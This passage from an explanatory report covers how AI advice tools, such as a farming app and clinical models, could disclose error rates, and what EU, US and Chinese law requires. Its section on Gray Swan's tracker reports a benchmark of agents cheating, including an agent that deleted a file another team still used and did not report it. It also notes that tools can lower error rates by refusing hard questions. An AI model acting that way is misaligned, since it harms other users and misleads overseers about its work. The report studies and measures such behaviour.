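| Weedkillers on major crops | 6 of 200 | 1% to 6% | 2 | 8 of 200 |
| Weedkillers on minor crops | 22 of 100 | 15% to 31% | 9 | 6 of 100 |

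Below the table are the details:

- Version: 4.2, which the company tested in October 2026 and has not changed since.
- Questions: 1,000 that farmers in Anhui typed into the app between May and August 2026, picked at random within each type.
- Graders: two university agronomists who did not know which answers came from the app. They disagreed on 46 answers, and a third agronomist decided those.
- What counts as wrong: an answer that contradicts the product label or the provincial guide, or leaves out a restriction that would change what the farmer should do.
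- What counts as dangerous: a wrong answer that could destroy a crop or poison somebody.
- Refusals: the app declined another 31 questions, 24 of them about weedkillers on minor crops.
- Not tested: drone spraying, greenhouse crops and questions with photographs.

The statement deliberately gives no overall error rate. The app got 66 of the 1,000 test questions wrong, but 6.6% is not the rate farmers would see, because the testers included far more questions about minor crops than farmers normally ask. If 1% of real questions are about weedkillers on minor crops, 9% about weedkillers on major ones, 20% about pests and the rest about sowing and fertiliser, the average error rate is about 5%, which hides the 22% rate for weedkillers on minor crops.

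The column for county advisers shows farmers when to use the app. The app did slightly better than the advisers on sowing dates and fertiliser, though the difference could be due to chance. It did much worse on weedkillers for minor crops. In places with no adviser, the fair comparison is with whoever farmers do ask, such as the local dealer.

A medical alert needs two error rates, because it can miss a sick patient or raise a false alarm. Users of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan would have read that it missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and that 88 of every 100 alerts were false. Those rates are much easier to act on than the area under the curve of 63% from the same study.

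### What clinicians want to know

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts in 2024. The clinicians wanted to know which patients a model had learned from, so they could judge whether it suited their own patient. Many found the area under the curve hard to interpret and preferred to see false positives and false negatives. They also wanted to be told about specific limits, such as that a model does not apply during pregnancy. They wanted all this inside the software, with a short summary first and more detail on request.

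The researchers showed clinicians three existing formats. Model Cards, which Google introduced, are short technical descriptions written mainly for developers. Model Facts follows the pattern of the fact boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for journal articles about prediction models. The clinicians liked the first page of Model Facts best, but it left out the size of the training data and which patients the developers had excluded. They liked Model Cards least, and nobody thought any of the three was enough.

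The AI experts and clinicians did not all agree on how forceful a warning should be. Some AI experts wanted the software to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended group. One clinician objected that some 72-year-olds are fitter than their age suggests, so a doctor should decide. Clinicians also expected colleagues to ignore pop-ups and not read disclaimers.

A study of sixteen volunteers can show what belongs on a list, but not how many doctors want each item or whether it would help them. Some requests may also be misguided. Several participants took a large training set as a sign of a good model, but Epic's first sepsis model had a very large one and still did badly at Michigan. The number of cases in a test on similar patients would be more useful to them.

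### Do people act on what they learn?

In Tanzania, telling farmers about test results did change what they bought. Before the trial by Michelson and colleagues, 77% of farmers had doubts about urea fertilizer, and on average they expected two bags in ten to be bad. Fewer than 1% of samples had failed laboratory tests. The researchers randomly picked half of the 100 markets in one region. Shops in those markets put up posters and handed out pamphlets explaining that the local urea was good, and the researchers held meetings in about 75 nearby villages. They worked with a public university that farmers knew and trusted, and used separate teams to share the results and interview farmers.

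The farmers' average concern fell by 30%, and the share who used urea rose by 10 percentage points, mostly because of first-time users. The effect on maize yields was not statistically significant, but this isn't strong evidence that the extra urea failed to help. If urea raises a farmer's harvest by 30% and 10 more farmers in 100 use it, the average harvest rises by only 3%. A survey of about 1,000 farmers would probably miss that. The researchers lost a third of the original farmers by the second survey, though at similar rates in both groups.

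Removing doubt may not be the only reason the posters worked. In the season before the trial, 40% of the farmers with concerns had bought urea, the same share as those without. Perhaps the meetings also reminded farmers about urea, or the farmers took the university's visit as a recommendation.

An AI vendor's message is usually harder to get across than the one about urea, which has one main property to test, doesn't change with updates, and had good test results. The trial shows that a trusted body can reduce unjustified distrust, but it didn't test whether bad news makes people more careful.

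In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some learned beforehand that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, but people followed the model more when the stated accuracy was higher.

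Halfway through, participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases, and its stated accuracy mattered less after that. In a second experiment, some participants learned that it had been right only 55% of the time, and from then on its stated accuracy made almost no difference.

The stated accuracy had a small effect even before people saw results. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the task with 1,224 people and told them the model was either 60% or 90% accurate. Among those who saw the less accurate predictions, the higher figure raised people's average belief that a prediction was correct by only 2.7 percentage points and made them 5.5 points more likely to give up their own answer when the model disagreed.

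Once participants learned how the model had done on 20 cases, that result affected their trust more than the stated accuracy did. Rechkemmer and Yin think this may be irrational because 20 cases are so few. But a 90% accurate model would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 tries, so people who saw that result had good reason to reject the claim of 90% accuracy. If the model had got 16 right, they should have kept an open mind, since a 90% accurate model does that badly or worse about 13% of the time.

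Publishing an accuracy figure can also make users trust a poor tool more. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants trusted a deception-detection model's predictions more when they came with an accuracy figure, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Publishing the human adviser's accuracy beside the tool's could make this less likely, though that needs testing.

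Explaining an accuracy figure better may not be enough. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily help them use the system better.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants got advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw separate advice for each type of data the AI used, or explanations, or both. Participants correctly followed or rejected the advice in 61.8% of cases with the basic advice and 66.9% with both additions. But someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75%. The extra information made people follow the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

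An average error rate probably has the same weakness, since it can raise or lower a person's trust but doesn't show which answers to doubt. Describing where a tool tends to fail looks more useful. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which such descriptions helped people catch an AI's errors in three tasks. They call this promising but say the evidence is limited, and none of the studies they reviewed compared risky subjects with safe ones. In the model statement, separating the question types matters more than giving an exact percentage for each.

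### Objections to publishing error rates

Frequent updates can soon make a published error rate out of date, which is a good reason to attach each rate to a version. When the company replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3, the farming app should show that nobody has tested the new version yet. If only 150 of the 1,000 recommendations have changed, people can regrade just those in about 12 hours. An urgent safety fix could go out first and be tested afterwards.

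Vendors will also try to look good. They can train the tool on the test questions, choose easy ones, or define errors narrowly, much as the tractor makers quoted the power of a bare engine. A tool can also lower its error rate by refusing hard questions or giving vague answers, so the number of refusals and unhelpful answers has to appear next to the number of wrong ones. A vendor that pays for a test may hide unfavorable results. Blanchard and colleagues cite an AI weapons scanner company that removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned.

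Testing costs little per user for a popular app but a lot for a small one. The $4,200 test comes to more than $80 a user when there are only 50 users. Michelson and colleagues report that small fertiliser sellers often can't afford independent testing either. A university or ministry could run one test for many tools, as Nebraska did for tractors. Otherwise, a strict rule might drive out small vendors with good products, as may have happened with some of Nebraska's 35 early withdrawals. A vendor that can't afford any test can still tell users, at almost no cost, that nobody has tested the tool.

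A company that publishes its error rates when its rivals don't may lose customers to a worse product. Voluntary disclosure could therefore put the most honest vendors at a disadvantage, which is an argument for a shared test or a rule that covers all vendors.

People ask general-purpose chatbots about everything, so OpenAI could not publish an error rate for every question that ChatGPT might get. But vendors can see from their logs which high-stakes subjects come up most, such as medicine doses, pesticides and tax, and can publish error rates for those. Outsiders have already done some of this with far less information. The triage test of ChatGPT Health described earlier exposed a serious weakness with only 60 cases. A clinic or cooperative that builds its own service on a general model can test the narrower range of questions that its users ask.

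### Error rates from a third party

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. It has reports on 78 model releases and covers 17 benchmarks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out that most public data on AI safety comes from the developers themselves.

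One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan deals with several of the objections above. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, lists its corrections in a public changelog, and reports each release separately because models from the same company can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so knowing only that Google made a model would be little help to a buyer. The tracker also shows that testers can measure a general-purpose model if they choose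 specific tasks.

It still falls well short of the model statement. Cheating by agents is a different fault from giving farmers bad advice, and the headline results include no human comparison. Each cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, and a buyer would want to know which pattern it is closer to. One of the models in the tracker also carries Gray Swan's name, so readers have reason to look at the company's independence policy.

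Unlike Nebraska's engineers, Gray Swan can't keep a product off the market. Its results help only people who know which model they are using, and many apps don't name their model.

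## What does the law require vendors and deployers to disclose?

In December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States has a law for farming apps like Nebraska's tractor-testing law. Companies that make these apps don't have to test them or tell users how often they are wrong. The EU will require accuracy figures for some clinical and hiring tools, but only from late 2027 or 2028. In the United States, vendors can mostly publish nothing, but they can face legal action if they publish a misleading figure. The EU's new product liability rules start on 9 December, and an American disclosure rule for hospital software ends on 28 December.

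### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A company that develops a system and sells it under its own name is a "provider", which is roughly the same as a vendor. A "deployer" is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls deployers "users". A three-doctor clinic that uses an AI tool is therefore a deployer, and so is a farmer who asks a chatbot about a commercial crop.

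Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the metrics used, and what could change that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for specific groups of people. A clinic would then have much of the information in the farming app's model statement. However, the Act doesn't specify a metric, so a provider might report only the area under the curve, which many clinicians find hard to interpret. The Act also doesn't require a comparison with human advisers or a separate count of dangerous errors.

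Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to measure the error rate on their own cases. A hospital will receive the vendor's accuracy figure, but the article doesn't explicitly require the hospital to show it to the doctors on the ward.

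A deployer can also become a provider. If a clinic sets up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, including the accuracy statement.

### When the high-risk duties start

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, such as many medical devices. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gives the EU more time.

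Some clinical tools may never have to meet the duties in full:

- A system that is already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. AI vendors update their products often, so a lot depends on which updates count as significant.
- By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, so that some duties can be reduced. Article 13 is among the articles it may limit.
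- In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed changing how the Act treats medical devices. The July 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the group to which the full duties apply, but left medical devices in it.

### Which tools fall outside the high-risk class

A system's classification depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. Software meant to inform diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, which makes it high-risk. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage as high-risk. A tool that drafts letters or books appointments is not high-risk, and a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a doctor asks it about a patient.

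Among tools a small firm might use, one that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a chatbot that advises on prices, contracts or tax is not. Advice on pests, fertiliser and spraying isn't on any of the high-risk lists, so an app like Wu's would not be high-risk, even though its bad advice can destroy a field. The AI that prevents a driverless sprayer from hitting someone falls under machinery law.

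Three lighter duties cover tools outside the class, but none requires anyone to tell a farmer a tool's error rate. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the postponement did not affect this duty. Providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Companies that make general-purpose models must describe the models' capabilities and limits to the firms that build on them.

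### Suing over a defective AI product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

This may push vendors to keep test results more than to publish them. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, which could include its error rates. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor can't protect itself by never measuring its errors, because liability doesn't depend on what it knew.

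The directive gives farmers and firms little protection. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but excludes property used exclusively for work, such as a commercial sesame crop. It also excludes purely financial losses, so a business owner who loses money on bad pricing advice has no claim under it.

Even injured patients could face difficulty, because the directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on a sore foot for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A vendor could argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also information. A patient could reply that the software that produced the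 dose is defective. Courts have yet to decide this.

### American hospital software

The United States came closest to a general disclosure rule with HTI-1, a federal regulation on software for health records. Federal certification of this software is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

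From January 2025, certified health record software that included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to show users 31 "source attributes". These covered who developed and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, what data it had learned from, its known risks, and how well it performed in tests. The developer could choose the performance measure. If nobody had tested the tool on outside data, the developer could state that the information was unavailable. The duty applied only to tools the health record company supplied, so a hospital that connected another vendor's tool could end up with blank fields.

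In October 2026 the health department's technology office finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes the 31 attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule's procedure, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old duties still formally apply for a few weeks. The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the proposal, which Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* describes as removing 34.

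Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the dispute. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the information's main readers were the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software.

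The office is probably right about clinicians, since the ones Mingels and colleagues interviewed expected their peers not to read disclaimers. But a purchasing committee needs the figures only once, before it signs. A large hospital can now demand them in its contract, while a three-doctor clinic can ask but has no committee and little power to insist.

The same article reports that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that reviews treatment requests in six states. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved once clinicians had reviewed them, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Doctors and patients would want to know this figure, although it isn't quite an error rate, because the AI may be meant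 to pass doubtful cases to people.

### Decision support that the FDA does not review

The FDA usually publishes a summary for each medical device it reviews, which often includes how well the device performed. Since 2016, however, federal law has exempted software from this review if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must make recommendations to a health professional rather than to a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

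In January 2026 the FDA made the exemption easier to use. It had previously expected such software to offer several options. Now it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate".

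The fourth condition comes closest to a duty to disclose. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its label describe the intended patients, the data required, and, in plain language, how the vendor developed and validated the tool. A vendor that leaves all this out risks having its tool treated as a device. But the guidance isn't binding, and a description of a validation study doesn't have to include an error rate.

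The exemption assumes that professionals will catch bad recommendations if they can see the reasons for them. The health workers in Kano filtered their model's advice poorly, which suggests otherwise. Busy doctors also have little time to review recommendations. For this reason, the FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that raises alarms for emergencies such as sepsis as a device. By then, however, hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis model for years without FDA clearance.

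General chatbots that answer medical questions are a newer problem. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper imposes no duties so far.

### When a vendor advertises a figure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against any company that makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, because its model had learned to classify only academic writing.

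The FTC's final order, approved in August 2025, bars Workado from claiming any level of accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and report to the FTC for several years. Each breach could cost it up to $53,088. The order binds only Workado, which did not formally admit wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop.

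The case depended on which kinds of input the accuracy figure covered. A farming app that scores 98% on routine questions about sowing could draw the same complaint if its advertisements led farmers to expect that accuracy on questions about herbicides. An update could also expose the company to a complaint, since it needs evidence when it makes the claim and may have tested only the old version. What counts as reliable evidence for AI is still unsettled, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025).

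Texas brought a similar case over an error rate against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate of less than one in 100,000, which is the same rate. The attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", and the company signed a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denies wrongdoing and stands by its figure, and the state published no rate of its own, so the case doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

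The figure would have been very hard to support by checking summaries. By the rule of three, showing that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries takes about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

The settlement lasts five years and involved no payment. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that Pieces must either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It must also tell its hospital customers about known limits and harmful misuses. These terms are closer to the model statement than any others American law has imposed on a vendor of clinical AI, but they apply only to Pieces.

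Both cases give a cautious vendor a reason to publish nothing, because a company that advertises no figure can't be wrong about it. But careful disclosure isn't especially risky. The farming app's model statement would be defensible if the tests took place as described. The risk comes mostly from advertising a single flattering number without defining it.

### When the app contradicts the pesticide label

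In the United States, it is a federal offence to use a registered pesticide in a way inconsistent with its label, with some exceptions. Unless the label forbids it, a farmer may use a lower dose than the label gives, or treat a pest it doesn't mention, as long as it lists the crop. Spraying a crop that isn't listed is illegal, whoever recommended it. A first offence by a farmer often brings only a warning, but residues of a pesticide not approved for a crop can make the harvest illegal to sell. The EU also requires users to follow the label.

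When an AI app contradicts a pesticide's label, the farmer who follows the app breaks the law, but the app's vendor generally doesn't. Chinese regulations also require users to follow the crops, doses and methods on the label. If the fomesafen label did not list sesame, which seems likely, Wu was formally at fault. The same regulations require pesticide dealers to ask buyers about their problem, recommend products properly and explain their correct use. No equivalent duty seems to apply to apps. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to take steps to make AI output more accurate, but not to publish how accurate it is.

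American law forbids selling a pesticide with claims that differ substantially from those in its registration, so a chemical company whose chatbot recommended its pesticide for a crop not listed in the registration could be liable. This rule does not apply to an independent app that sells no pesticides. Some states also license human advisers. California, for example, requires a licence to recommend agricultural pesticides, but it is unclear whether this applies to chatbots.

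If the label itself is wrong, the farmer has a better case. The label on a new Dow herbicide recommended it wherever peanuts are grown, but in 2000 it damaged the crops of a group of Texas growers whose soil was too alkaline. Dow argued that federal pesticide law blocked their claims. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not block claims that a product was defective, poorly tested or not as promised. A farmer with a similar loss from an app's advice would have to sue under ordinary state law, without a federally approved label to cite.

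### How far disclaimers protect a vendor

A disclaimer protects a vendor best against business customers. American courts usually enforce contract terms between businesses that exclude lost profits or limit damages to what the customer paid, which is nothing for a free app. Farmers, clinics and shop owners are businesses, so the law protects them less than it protects someone using the same chatbot for personal reasons.

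It protects a vendor much less in three other situations:

- **Misleading advertising.** The FTC's long-standing position is that small print can't correct a false impression created by the main claim. "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a page doesn't excuse "98% accurate" at the top.
- **Injury in the EU.** Vendors can't contract out of the Product Liability Directive, and a warning doesn't by itself make a defective product safe.
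- **A company's own products.** Air Canada had to honour its chatbot's misleading information about its fares, as the previous section described.

Courts can also treat a warning as evidence that the company took reasonable care. In a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim from a user who had received wrong information about a university from an AI app. The app had also generated a promise of compensation if the information was wrong. The court classed the app as a service, so the user had to prove fault, and it counted the company's prominent warnings about the AI's limits in the company's favor. Wu never noticed the warning in his app, so a court might first have to decide whether it was prominent enough.

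People who rely on a government's chatbot may have even less protection. In 1947 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government didn't have to pay two Idaho brothers whose wheat had died in a drought. A local official had told them that federal crop insurance covered the whole crop, but the published regulations excluded most of it. By the same logic, a café owner who refused cash on the advice of New York's MyCity chatbot could still face a fine.

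A vendor's disclaimer doesn't protect the practitioner. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation still owes the patient a reasonable standard of care, and the vendor's instruction to check the tool's output makes the doctor's position worse.

### Who must tell whom

In this table, "error rate" includes any required measure of accuracy. A "No" in the last column means the law does not require a vendor to tell users anything about how often the tool is wrong.

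| Sector and tool | Who must disclose | To whom | What | Error rate required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, EU: certified diagnostic software | Vendor | Clinic or hospital | Accuracy, metrics and known limits | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |
| Clinic, EU: emergency triage tool | Vendor | Clinic or hospital | The same | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Clinic, US: predictive tool in certified record software | Vendor | Hospital or clinic | 31 source attributes | Yes, until 28 December 2026, then no |
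| Clinic, US: FDA-reviewed device | Vendor | FDA, which usually publishes a summary | Evidence of safety and performance | Usually, but the measure varies |
| Clinic, US: exempt decision support | Vendor | Clinician | Basis for each recommendation | No |
| Small firm, EU: hiring tool | Vendor | Firm | Accuracy, metrics and known limits | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Small firm, EU: hiring tool | Firm | Job applicants | That it uses such a tool | No |
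| Small firm, EU: chatbot for prices, contracts or tax | Vendor | User | That it is an AI | No |
| Small firm, US: the same chatbot | Nobody | – | Nothing, but any claim needs evidence | No |
| Farm, EU: advice app | Vendor | Farmer | That it is an AI | No |
| Farm, US: advice app | Nobody | – | Nothing, but any claim needs evidence | No |
| Farm, EU and US: the pesticide itself | Manufacturer | Farmer | Permitted crops, doses and precautions, on the label | No |
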